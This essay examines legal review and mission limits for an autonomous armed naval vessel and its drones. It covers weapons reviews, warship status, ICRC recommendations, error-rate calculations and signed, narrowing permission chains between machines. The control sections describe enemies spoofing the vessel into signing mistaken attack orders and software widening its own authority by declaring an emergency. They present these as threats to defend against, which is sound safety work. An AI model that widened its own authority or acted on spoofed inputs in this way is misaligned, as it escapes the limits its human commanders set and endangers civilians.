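Commanders apply those three rules to particular attacks, but a weapons review comes before the weapon enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out reviews.

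The United States and Israel have not joined Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires states to review new weapons, but both conduct such reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty, requires it. The Red Cross derives a duty to review from the obligation to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions. Buchan agrees that this obligation requires a check before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but he thinks Article 36 is broader, applying from the first study of a weapon and covering all the international law that binds the state, including human rights and environmental law.

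The reviewer first has to decide what counts as part of the weapon. Buchan includes any sensor or software that is critical to enabling an attack. He treats the whole of Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system as one weapon, because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. By that reasoning, the vessel and its drones also count as one weapon for the review.

Buchan would class the software in the approval version, in which a human selects the target, as a "means of warfare", as he does Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which suggest targets to human analysts. On that view, a party to the protocol would have to review the software. But American policy calls for reviews only of weapons and weapon systems, so an American lawyer might not review it.

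A review covers a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. A buyer cannot rely on the legal opinion of the manufacturer or another state. Reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions. Buchan imagines a robotic vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist based on those results. For the patrol vessel, the conditions would concern wave height, visibility and traffic.

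Good test results are not enough to show that a system complies with the law, because engineers often cannot explain why a neural network labels an image as it does. Buchan warns that, without an explanation, a strong record "may be more luck than judgement". That seems too harsh for a result that holds over thousands of varied trials. The worry is better founded for conditions the trials left out, which an enemy will look for. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military transport.

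### When the software or the group changes

Disguise also forces navies to change software after the review. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a workshop scenario in which friendly sensors stopped recognising enemy tanks after the enemy put tyres on them, which prompted a software update. At sea, an enemy might use nets and a false cabin to disguise an attack boat as a fishing boat. An update that helps the software recognise such boats may also make it more likely to mistake real fishing boats for attack boats.

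Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but letting a defensive cyber program pursue attackers into their own networks would. Australia plans to extend reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their time in service, which Buchan considers more than Article 36 requires. Under his test, the update for disguised boats should still count, even if it alters only a few lines of code, because it changes which boats the vessel may attack.

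A full review of every update could take so long that the enemy has a new disguise before it is finished. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* suggests extending to AI the "software reviews" and "operational legal reviews" that experts have proposed for cyber weapons. For the patrol vessel, engineers could rerun a fixed set of tests after each update and send the result to a lawyer if the error rate for any type of civilian ship had risen. That only works if somebody knows that the software has changed. A program that learns during the patrol changes without triggering a review, so the safest condition is to switch off learning before departure.

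A group of machines is also hard to review when its members change. Suppose each of the vessel's four drone berths can hold any of three models, and each model comes in two software versions. That makes six kinds of drone and 126 possible groups of four, more than any legal office will review for one boat. Buchan regards attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones as a method of warfare that needs its own review. The state could therefore review the method once, together with a list of approved drones, software versions and the job that each may do. Anything outside the list would count as new. This review would still miss some faults, such as two camera drones that both report 90% certainty but have different error rates.

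### Whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship

In the traditional law of naval warfare, only warships may exercise belligerent rights, which include attacking enemy ships and stopping merchant vessels. In 1856, states abolished privateering, the licensing of private ships to raid enemy trade. The definition of a warship grew out of the need to tell a state's own forces from private raiders. Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must be a ship, belong to a state's armed forces and carry that state's marks, have a commissioned officer in command, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

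*From technology to law*, an academic article on sea drones, accepts that an uncrewed craft can be a ship, fly a naval flag and have an officer who commands it from ashore. But it interprets "manned" as requiring people on board, so a fully uncrewed vessel fails the crew condition. If software makes the decisions without human oversight, the vessel also fails the command condition, because only a person can hold a commission. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that Article 94 of the convention requires ships to have crews, which casts doubt on whether these craft are ships.

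American naval lawyers disagree. The US handbook allows an officer and crew to command and operate a warship remotely. The 2025 edition of the Newport Manual, a restatement of naval law from the US Naval War College, goes further. According to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), it accepts that a vessel operating "independently of human decision-making" may still have a commanding officer and a crew who serve ashore or on another ship. The United States is not a party to the convention but treats most of it, including Article 29, as customary law.

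The plain wording favours requiring a crew on board. But if the aim was to restrict violence at sea to disciplined forces that answer to a state, naval sailors at a control station serve that aim as well as sailors on the vessel. Requiring people on board also has an odd result, since *From technology to law* concedes that a crew who only worked the guns would be enough. Lawfare raises the similar question of whether a civilian mariner aboard an American uncrewed vessel would affect its status.

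The American reading is persuasive for a boat that someone steers by remote control. It is less persuasive for the strike version, because an attack could begin and end during a 40-minute outage, when the officer ashore cannot give an order. During the outage, "command" would consist entirely of instructions written before departure.

*From technology to law* sets out what depends on the answer:

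| | If the vessel is a warship | If it is only a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking military objectives | The vessel may attack in its own right | The state may use it to attack, as it would a mine or torpedo |
| Stopping and searching merchant ships | Lawful, but hardly practicable without people | The vessel has no such right |
| Sailing through another state's territorial sea | It may claim innocent passage | It has no right of passage, and its presence may violate sovereignty |
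| Another state attacks it | This could justify self-defence | The attack would not in itself justify self-defence, though it might still be unlawful |

Status therefore affects where the vessel can sail and whom it can stop more than whether it can attack. Ukraine usually calls its Magura boats drones or weapons and has apparently not classified them as warships, yet they reportedly sank a Russian corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship in 2024. The Newport Manual also classes remotely controlled, expendable boats filled with explosives as weapons. The patrol vessel is harder to classify because it launches other weapons and returns to port. Under the American approach, an uncrewed vessel that fights must either have warship status itself or launch from a warship, so a patrol vessel that leaves port alone would need warship status.

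### Collisions, neutral ships, surrender and survivors

The 1972 collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times by sight and hearing. The drafters wrote this rule for sailors, and whether cameras and microphones can satisfy it is unsettled. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* notes that scholars also debate whether an uncrewed platform is a vessel at all. Even if it is not, a navy would still have to keep it from hitting other ships.

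The regulations also affect targeting. When two power-driven vessels are on crossing courses, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side must normally give way, while the other holds its course and speed. If the patrol vessel should give way to a ferry, the ferry is obeying the rules when it keeps coming. Software that scored a steady approach as a sign of attack would therefore rate ships as more threatening for following the rules.

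Many of the 90 ships may belong to countries outside the war. A warship can stop a neutral merchant ship and search it for goods bound for the enemy, but the search needs people who can climb aboard and read the cargo papers. The patrol vessel has no crew, so it can only watch a suspicious freighter or call for a crewed ship. Belligerents must also keep their fighting out of neutral territorial waters, so the software needs accurate boundaries and a reliable position, even when an enemy jams satellite navigation.

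An attacker must spare an enemy who surrenders. A ship's crew may signal surrender by lowering the flag, showing a white one, stopping the engines or taking to the lifeboats, and the software would have to recognise any of these signs even with an armed drone already on its way. The attack must then stop, even though the attacking vessel has nowhere to put prisoners. People have to decide in advance which signs stop an attack and who will go out to take charge of the crew.

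After each engagement, the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the parties to take all possible measures, without delay, to search for and collect the shipwrecked. An uncrewed vessel cannot treat burns or pull an unconscious sailor from the water, but it could release life rafts, keep a camera drone over the survivors and broadcast their position on the distress channel, which nearby ships would hear even with the satellite link down. The broadcast might reveal the vessel's own position. The duty falls on the state whether or not the vessel has a crew, so the navy should arrange for a rescue ship or aircraft before the patrol.

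### The mine rules of 1907

Automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them and need no operator, are older than computers. In Hague Convention VIII of 1907, whose text the US State Department publishes, governments acknowledged that they could not ban these mines and regulated them instead. Unanchored mines must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless if they miss. States that lay anchored mines must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping. If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit.

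The convention has limited force as binding law. It applies only if every state in the war is a party. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and that it strictly concerns only contact mines, not modern mines that sense a ship's magnetic field or noise. The study also concludes that the convention has influenced customary law on sea mines. But the patrol vessel is not a mine, and no court is likely to rule that the one-hour limit binds it.

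*From technology to law* proposes adapting the rule for future law. Sea drones would have to neutralise themselves within an hour of losing contact with their operators, and one-way attack craft would have to do so after missing their targets. An hour is far too long for the patrol case. A mine drifting at two knots covers two nautical miles in that time, while a drone flying at 60 knots covers 60, three times the width of the box. Since the satellite link never fails for more than 40 minutes, the vessel could attack throughout every outage without breaking the proposed rule.

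The torpedo rule applies better to the armed drone because it sets no time limit. Under this rule, a drone that missed or lost its assigned boat could not look for another. It would have to return, or disarm itself and ditch in clear water.

### British work on uncrewed naval vessels

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I and the law of the sea convention, and it is still working out how to regulate and classify uncrewed naval vessels. *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Ben Obese-Jecty, a member of Parliament, asked what progress the Ministry of Defence had made since July. The defence minister Luke Pollard replied that "work continues" with the Defence Maritime Regulator on the current framework, but gave no completion date. He added that all the Royal Navy's autonomous maritime systems operate under the defence maritime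 regulations, the ministry's framework for health, safety and the environment. The Defence Maritime Regulator's *DSA03 DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* applies these regulations throughout a system's life.

"Classification" can also mean technical certification. Riviera reports that Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, issued its first certificate for an unmanned marine system in February 2025, to the Royal Navy's 11-metre uncrewed minehunter Hydra. Such a certificate does not establish that a vessel is a warship under Article 29 or that its targeting is lawful.

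The Society of Maritime Industries, a trade body for British manufacturers, complains that the certification framework puts a disproportionate burden on uncrewed systems that pose materially less risk to third parties and the environment than crewed equivalents. This is a fair point about a small survey boat, but it is much weaker for an armed vessel, whose danger to others depends little on whether it has a crew. A regulator could reduce the paperwork for the survey boat and still require separate evidence about weapons.

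### Whether existing law is enough

Those who think existing law suffices can point out that it covers every stage of the patrol. The weapons review applies before deployment, the three rules govern each attack, and the duty to rescue applies afterwards, and none of these has an exception for software. Buchan adds that a review can give commanders practical guidance as well as keep unlawful weapons out of use.

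Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision, argues that autonomous weapons threaten to undermine a body of law built around "morally engaged human decision-making". On this view, a machine could follow every rule an engineer can write down and still remove the moment when a person considers whether to kill. Some lawyers base a similar objection on the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision that appeals to humanity and the public conscience to protect people in cases the treaties do not cover. They would make the clause a separate test for new weapons, but Buchan thinks state practice supports using it only as an aid to interpreting other rules.

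Reviewers can reject a badly designed vessel under existing law, but the law is too vague to help them agree on a borderline one. It sets no maximum error rate, no minimum distance from a ferry and no limit on how long a vessel may operate without contact. Two states could approve very different machines in good faith, and outsiders would struggle to compare the results because states usually keep weapons reviews secret. This is one reason supporters of a new treaty want common limits.

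### The strike version under review

Suppose the satellite link fails at 02:05. Five minutes later, the radar picks up a small boat five nautical miles away, heading for the vessel at 28 knots and sending no radio identity signal. A camera drone films four people aboard and a long object under a tarpaulin. The software labels the boat "attack craft, 93%" and selects it as a target.

The attack fails the test of distinction. Smugglers also travel fast at night without a radio signal, and although they are criminals, they are still civilians. Fishermen hurrying home with a mast on deck could look the same. The 93% figure does not make the attack lawful, and it may not match the software's real error rate at night.

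Precautions are a problem too. The boat could arrive in about 11 minutes, so waiting for the link may be impossible, but the vessel could turn away, show lights and broadcast a warning. If the boat then attacked, the navy would lose equipment but no sailors, so an immediate strike is hard to call reasonable unless the vessel is guarding a ship with people aboard. If the four people saw the armed drone and raised their hands, the software would need a way to recognise this as surrender.

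A reviewer should therefore refuse to approve the strike version against small boats in this area. A human would still have to select those targets. The reviewer could approve attacks on a single class of ship, a 60-metre missile corvette that only the enemy operates. Its hull is distinctive, it is a military objective by nature, and nearby civilian vessels are easier to detect than a crew's intentions. Before each attack, a camera drone would have to take a close look at the ship, and no other ship could be within a fixed distance. Before approval, the navy would have to show that the drones break off when a crew surrenders and arrange for the rescue of survivors.

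## Setting limits on the mission before launch

A reviewer who approves attacks on only one class of corvette has already set one limit on the autonomous vessel's mission. The other limits determine where the vessel may attack, for how long and how many times, and what ends its permission to attack. These limits let a commander control the weapon even if nobody will supervise its individual choices. For example, an officer who starts the patrol at midnight can require that any target be a corvette in a particular strip of water with no ferry nearby, without knowing which ship the software might select at 05:50. That ship may still be in port when the patrol starts.

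The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for limits on autonomous weapons since 2015. Its position paper, ICRC (2021), recommends human supervision and limits on the types of target and on the situations, duration, area and scale of use. It also recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. The ICRC wants these rules in a binding treaty, but in November 2026 states agreed only to spend two years developing an instrument whose legal status is undecided, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

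### The reason for each limit

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains why the limits have to be tight. Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC thinks it begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a human can judge whether a strike would be lawful. On this view, the officer who activates the weapon must be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. Nobody can do that for an unlimited mission. Each limit reduces the number of possible strikes the officer has to assess.

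A smaller area contains fewer ships that could trigger an attack by mistake. It is also easier to study beforehand, with a chart and a ferry timetable.

The mission's duration matters because the officer's knowledge of the traffic goes out of date. A typical ship crosses the patrol box in 80 minutes, so an officer who checked the traffic at midnight knows almost nothing specific about the ships in the box at 02:00.

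A limit on the number of engagements caps the damage that a fault can do before someone notices it. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions offers a precedent. It exempts some weapons that release fewer than ten explosives, provided that each explosive seeks a single target and can destroy or deactivate itself. The ICRC adds a legal reason for a limit, which is that an officer has to weigh the military advantage of each strike separately unless the strikes form part of one concerted attack. Sinking a second corvette, for example, may bring much less advantage than sinking the first.

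The recommendation on situations of use is the hardest to reconcile with the patrol case. The Red Cross recommends using autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, and the ICRC position paper gives the example of the high seas "far from shipping lanes or fishing areas". About 20 civilian ships are in the patrol box at any time, so a navy that followed this advice would not let the vessel attack there on its own. A UN group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) worked on a weaker version. *Rolling text*, its negotiating text of December 2025, called for states to keep such weapons within a defined perimeter to "minimize the likelihood" of harm to civilians.

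Permission should also end automatically when the facts behind it change, much as the 1907 rules required loose sea mines to become harmless. The ICRC wants a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism on autonomous weapons that people cannot monitor and switch off in time, along with a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose. The GGE on LAWS text would also bar a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. Under that rule, the patrol vessel could not decide on its own to extend its patrol to investigate a contact, or to chase a corvette past the boundary. Its software can enforce this by checking each order against the limits before sending it.

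Governments disagree about how much supervision must accompany these limits. According to a UN transcript, Türkiye holds that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The ICRC in effect argues that advance instructions are not enough on their own, because an attacker must do everything feasible to cancel an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian.

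### Why a warship is an easier target to define

The Red Cross would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as warships, tanks and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only because of their location, how they are used or how the enemy intends to use them. A hotel may be one while troops sleep in it, and a fishing boat's status could change if it lays mines one day and catches fish the next.

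If a mission limits attacks to one class of corvette, the software has to decide whether a hull matches a stored description, and a ship that matches at the start of the patrol will still match at the end. A different limit might allow attacks on any boat that approaches at more than 25 knots without a radio identity signal. The software could easily measure the speed, but the rule is sound only if speed and silence show that the crew intends to attack. A smuggler's boat would also meet these criteria, and any boat could stop meeting them by slowing down while the armed drone was in the air.

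The corvette limit is also easier to test. Engineers can show the software pictures of every other type of ship that uses the area and count how often it mistakes one for a corvette. They have no comparable list of innocent reasons for hurrying. The ICRC similarly compares two weapons. One is triggered by the signature of a type of military submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match. The other is meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, but fleeing civilians may be driving the same kind of truck.

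The July 2026 draft of the UN text dropped the restriction on targets. The Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to restore it in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. An autonomous weapon launched while the soldiers are on board could strike the bus after civilians have replaced them.

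A correctly identified corvette may still be the wrong target because it has surrendered or entered neutral waters. A limit set before launch leaves the software less to judge, but the software must still recognise surrender from the ship's behaviour, which is the hardest part of its job.

### The chance of an error among 90 ships

Suppose the software wrongly labels a civilian ship hostile 1% of the time, independently for each ship. The chance that it labels all 90 civilian ships on a patrol correctly is 0.99 to the power 90, or about 40%, so the chance of at least one error per patrol is about 60%. In the strike version, each error could lead to an attack on a civilian ship.

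There is also about a 23% chance of two or more errors. A limit of one engagement would keep the second error from causing a second attack, but it would not protect the first ship.

The table shows how other rules change the result. The rows for a second look assume that the vessel sends a camera drone to check every hostile label and attacks only if the drone's report confirms the label.

| Rule | Civilian ships exposed | Chance of a wrong hostile label, per ship | Chance of at least one, per patrol |
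|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 90 | 1% | 60% |
| Attack only in one sixth of the area | 15 | 1% | 14% |
| No attack in or near a shipping lane that 70 of the ships use | 20 | 1% | 18% |
| Second look that repeats half the errors | 90 | 0.5% | 36% |
| Second look that repeats one error in ten | 90 | 0.1% | 9% |
| One sixth of the area, and a second look that repeats one error in ten | 15 | 0.1% | 1.5% |

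The number of ships that enter the smaller area depends on its shape as well as its size. If ships cross the box on parallel courses, a strip 20 nautical miles long and 3.3 wide, laid along those courses, has a sixth of the box's area, and a sixth of the ships pass through it. A square of the same area is 8.2 nautical miles wide, so about 37 ships pass through it, which gives a 31% chance of an error.

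A second look with the camera helps less if the camera repeats the radar's mistakes. A long, low fishing boat may resemble an attack craft on both sensors, and the software that interprets the camera image may have been trained on the same poor selection of ships. The risk is therefore higher than it would be if the two sensors' mistakes were fully independent. In that case, the chance of a wrong label after both looks would be 1% of 1%, and the risk for the whole patrol would fall below 1%. A second look from another angle, or a few minutes later in better light, helps more than another frame from the same camera.

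The calculation also rests on other optimistic assumptions. It assumes that the 1% error rate comes from tests in conditions like those of the actual patrol. At 2%, the rate in the earlier example of false alarms, the chance of an error rises to 84%. The calculation also assumes that 1% is the rate per ship for the whole crossing, but software that looks at each ship repeatedly for 80 minutes has many chances to make an error. With ten independent looks at each ship and a 1% chance of error each time, at least one error would be almost certain. In practice, successive looks resemble one another, so the true risk lies somewhere between the original estimate and near certainty. A manufacturer's error rate per image is therefore a poor guide to the risk per patrol.

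The 1% error rate may also be an average that hides the bias against fishing boats described earlier. If the software mislabels 80 of the ships 0.5% of the time and ten fishing boats 5% of the time, the risk of at least one error is still about 60%, but fishing boats account for more than half of the expected errors.

Errors may not be independent from one ship to the next. For example, the software may mislabel ten boats of the same design in the same fog. For a given average error rate, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one error on a patrol but raises the chance of several. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's, among the reasons that autonomous weapons are less reliable in war. An enemy who finds one image that fools the software can use it again.

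Finally, navies patrol repeatedly, so the risk accumulates. Even with the smaller area and the good second look, the chance of at least one wrong hostile label over 30 patrols is about 36%. A commander may reasonably accept a 1.5% risk for one night, but someone more senior has to decide whether the total risk is acceptable.

### Limits for the patrol case

The following limits would suit a navy that has decided to let the vessel attack on its own despite the civilian traffic. They are therefore weaker than the Red Cross's recommendations. The numbers are illustrative.

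| Limit | Setting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | One class of 60-metre missile corvette that only the enemy operates | A human must select any other target |
| Area | Attack only in a strip of 20 by 3.3 nautical miles, outside the shipping lane; watch the whole box | A human must approve attacks elsewhere in the box |
| Duration | 30 minutes, renewable by an officer until the six-hour patrol ends | An officer must check the traffic every half hour |
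| Engagements | One ship, using either or both armed drones | A second corvette may escape |
| Other ships | None within one nautical mile of the target | The vessel loses some opportunities to attack |
| Second look | A camera drone confirms the class at close range | A few minutes' delay |
| Permission lapses | The link fails, the vessel's position becomes unreliable, visibility falls below the tested range, or the drone loses the target or sees a sign of surrender | An enemy can interrupt an attack by jamming |

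Any armed drone in flight turns back if permission lapses or if the corvette leaves the strip before the drone arrives. The corvette could often leave first, since crossing the strip the short way at 25 knots takes only eight minutes. The vessel can save time by sending the camera drone while the corvette is still outside the strip, because the limits allow the camera drone to watch the whole box.

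### Whether tight limits make the vessel useless

According to the ICRC position paper, supporters of autonomous weapons claim that these weapons can speed up attacks, close off an area without soldiers, keep attacking when communications fail, and operate in greater numbers than people could control remotely. The limits in the table reduce all of these benefits. A naval officer could fairly ask why anyone would buy an autonomous vessel and then forbid most of its autonomous functions.

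The limits apply only to what the vessel does alone. Outside them, it can still find a target, send a camera drone and ask a human for approval. While the link works, a narrow target list therefore delays attacks on other targets but does not prevent them. Armed forces already use tightly limited weapons effectively. The ICRC found that most autonomous weapons operate autonomously only for short periods, that many are fixed in place, and that people supervise almost all of them, partly because these limits also protect friendly forces. However, much of that experience comes from shooting down missiles, and a vessel hunting ships needs wider limits. Al-Monitor (2026) also quotes Laurent Gisel, head of the Red Cross's arms unit, as saying that armed forces now use these weapons "in broader environments", which increases the risk to civilians.

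Supporters also argue that software will follow the law better than people do. The ICRC considers this the wrong comparison, because people use the weapon in either case. The difference is whether they choose a specific target or let the weapon find one, and the ICRC says the second method is less precise because the user knows less about what the weapon will hit. The ICRC's argument is persuasive for small boats, whose conduct needs interpreting, but less certain for a distinctive corvette, which good software might recognise more reliably than a tired sailor looking at a blurred picture.

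The complaint about predictability is stronger for some limits than for others. Even if the enemy learns that the vessel attacks only corvettes, it is hard to make a 60-metre corvette look like a ferry. But the enemy could sail around the strip if it learned the boundary, so the navy should keep the boundary secret and change it between patrols. The commander, who needs to predict what the vessel will do, would still know the boundary. A corvette could also shelter close to a merchant ship, but the law would often forbid an attack there anyway, so the one-mile rule adds only a little protection.

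The rule about the satellite link limits the vessel the most, because an enemy with a jammer can disarm it when it is most useful. The navy could let permission last for ten minutes after the link fails, long enough for a drone at 60 knots to fly ten nautical miles and finish an attack. Two or three civilian ships would enter the box unseen in that time, and nobody could stop a mistaken attack. With this much traffic and no crew aboard to protect, the navy should accept the loss. In an empty stretch of ocean, or with a troopship to defend, a commander might reasonably choose the ten minutes.

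The limit on engagements reduces the mission's effectiveness least, because the vessel has only two armed drones and may need both for one corvette. The delay from a second look also matters little against a ship that takes minutes to cross the area, although the check would reject some real targets. If the radar and the camera each recognised 95% of corvettes independently, requiring both would reduce the share recognised to about 90%. The one-mile rule would block about one attack in seven at the box's average traffic. The target list rules out few attacks if the enemy fights with corvettes, but many if it fights from converted fishing boats, which the software is also most likely to misidentify.

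## Building checks into the orders that machines send each other

Mission limits work only if every machine in the tasking chain checks its actions against them. If the drones in the patrol case obeyed every order from the vessel, a fault in the vessel could send one of them to attack a ferry in the shipping lane, whatever limits the commander had signed. The drones therefore need a way to check the vessel's orders.

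Much of the recent design work on this problem comes from office software. Companies run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and pass parts of the work to other agents, and engineers want to stop an agent that should only summarise files from deleting them. These designs are new, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that they agree on the main points but calls that agreement an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. The designs also need changes before they suit weapons, because nobody can undo a missile strike.

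### One order, step by step

Suppose an officer ashore checks the traffic at 03:00 and renews the vessel's permission to attack until 03:30. At 03:06 the radar detects a contact in the strip where the commander allows attacks. The vessel sends a camera drone, which identifies a corvette of the listed class with no other ship within one nautical mile. At 03:12 the vessel sends an order to an armed drone.

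According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a permission for an AI agent should specify the resource, the allowed operation and its limits, an expiry time, any approval required, and whether the agent may pass the permission on. An order to a drone could follow the same pattern.

| Part of the order | Content | What the drone compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Attack contact 61, a corvette of the listed class | The only target class in the drone's memory |
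| Area | Six nautical miles of the strip's length | The boundary of the whole strip |
| Permitted actions | Approach, confirm the class, strike once; give no orders to other drones | The list of actions open to an armed drone |
| Expiry | 03:22 | 03:30, when the officer's renewal runs out |
| Human authority | The officer's signed renewal of 03:00, attached in full | The officer's public key, which technicians loaded in port |
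| Sender, recipient and number | Vessel to armed drone 1, order 17 | The number of the last order received, 16 |

The drone first checks who sent the order. The vessel adds a digital signature, a number that its software computes from the text of the order and a secret key. The drone carries a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot produce one. If anyone changes a single digit of the order on the way, the check fails. The order number guards against an enemy who records a genuine order and transmits it again with its signature intact.

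A valid signature shows which machine sent the order, but the drone must also check that the vessel had the authority to send it. In *AgentCap* (2026), a design for AI agents, each sender signs the permission it passes on. The verifying software works back from the last link to the source, checking at each link that the signature is valid and that the permission has not been widened or withdrawn. It repeats these checks every time instead of reusing earlier results. The patrol case has two links, the vessel's order and the officer's renewal. The vessel relays the renewal but cannot forge it, because it does not have the officer's secret key.

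Finally, the drone compares the order with limits that technicians stored in its memory before the patrol. A software fault might swap two digits in a coordinate, so that a correctly signed order gives a location in the shipping lane. A drone that checked only the signature would fly there, but one with its own copy of the boundary can reject the order and report the reason. This protection fails if the vessel can rewrite the drone's copy, so any change to the stored limits should require an officer's key.

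Stored limits also help when an enemy deceives the vessel. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy if an outsider tricks it into misusing its legitimate authority. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn of this risk in chains of AI agents in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper. An enemy who feeds the vessel a false radar signal does not need to steal its key, because the vessel's software will sign the mistaken order. The drone's limits would confine the resulting attack to the strip and the time before 03:30, but they could not reveal that the signal was false.

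A navy can check much of this logic before the patrol. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a study that Raytheon funded, describes missions as a series of steps. Each step ends in success, failure or an exception, such as the possible breach of a constraint, and each result leads to a fixed next step. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School arrived at this structure through their work on two underwater robots. The first, Phoenix, ran in the 1990s on a program modelled on a submarine commander's reasoning. It worked well at sea, but the researchers concluded that nobody could, in general, prove such reasoning correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, they used fixed steps and checked every possible outcome. A mission with eight steps, three possible results for each and no loops has at most 6,561 paths, which a computer can check in moments.

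British engineers did something similar in trials in Plymouth Sound in 2019, described in *An Experimental Approach to the Challenges of Mission Planning* (Turnock, Hoang and colleagues, 2022). One system planned missions for surface, underwater and aerial craft, and a mathematical model checked the plans. Such a check can show that a plan's steps fit together and respect the stated limits. But if the recognition software mistakes a coastal cargo ship for a corvette, a plan that passes the check will still send the craft to the wrong ship.

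### Permission that can only shrink

The central rule is that a drone may do only what the vessel may do, and the vessel may do only what the commander granted. The commander lets the vessel watch 400 square nautical miles and attack in 66 of them, and order 17 covers about 20 of those 66. The patrol lasts six hours, the officer's renewal lasts 30 minutes and the order lasts ten minutes. The order to the drone combines three kinds of delegation that *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes: scoped (limited to some actions or resources), conditional (valid only in certain circumstances) and temporal (limited in time).

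In *AgentCap*, a request that would widen authority counts as malformed, so the software discards it whatever the reasons for it. Some designers of access systems allow exceptions. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes research on "emergency delegation", which temporarily overrides the normal rules. That may be sensible for a doctor who urgently needs a patient's file, but on the patrol vessel the software could widen its own authority by declaring an emergency, so any wider permission should come from an officer.

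Recording the chain of orders does not enforce the rule. As *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out, existing standards can record who acted for whom without reducing what each program may do. A navy's log could correctly show that an officer authorised the vessel and the vessel authorised the drone, even if the vessel had given the drone all of its own permissions.

Even if each permission is narrower than the one it came from, together they can allow more than the commander approved. The commander allowed an attack on one ship. If the vessel orders each of its two armed drones to attack one ship, each order is within the limit, but two ships could be attacked. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for business transactions, deals with this by reserving an amount against the overall limit before issuing a single-use permission. The vessel could likewise reserve its one engagement for contact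 61, after which it could send the second drone only against the same corvette. If the first drone disappeared without reporting, the engagement would still count as used until an officer approved another. The navy might lose a chance to attack, but the vessel's software would not have to infer what had happened to the drone.

Two permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of an office program that can leak confidential files because it is allowed to read documents and send email. At sea, the camera drone is allowed to report a ship's position, and the armed drone is allowed to attack the ship at that position. If the corvette passes behind a tanker and the camera drone starts following the tanker by mistake, its reports will steer the weapon to the wrong ship. The armed drone could catch many of these errors by checking whether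 each new report is plausible. A corvette at 25 knots moves about 130 metres in ten seconds, so a report that it had moved much farther in that time, or tripled in length, would suggest an error.

The chain should also be short. *AgentCap* lets designers specify which kinds of agent may give tasks to which others, and how many times a task may be passed on. In the patrol case, a sensible rule would let the vessel task drones but bar drones from tasking anything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that information can disappear each time an agent summarises a job for another. The officer may have allowed attacks on corvettes in order to protect a convoy, for example, while order 17 mentions only contact 61. If the convoy turns for home, the drone cannot tell from the order that the reason for the attack has gone.

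Tomašev and colleagues call the range of instructions that an agent carries out without scrutiny its "zone of indifference". In a long chain, a small misunderstanding can pass through every agent because none of them questions it. The researchers want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and challenge them or ask a human. That approach suits a chatbot better than a drone on a five-minute flight. For the drone, it would be safer to turn the officer's reason into a condition that the vessel can test, such as cancelling the attack once the convoy is more than 30 nautical miles away.

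### Permission to look and permission to attack

The vessel should hold separate permissions for looking and attacking, because a mistaken attack can sink a ferry, while a mistaken look usually wastes only some fuel. Permission to look can cover the whole patrol box and continue when the satellite link fails, while permission to attack stays within the tighter limits set before launch. An order to look must never imply permission to attack. If both camera drones were busy and the vessel sent an armed drone to look at a contact, the drone's weapon would stay locked until the drone received a separate attack order.

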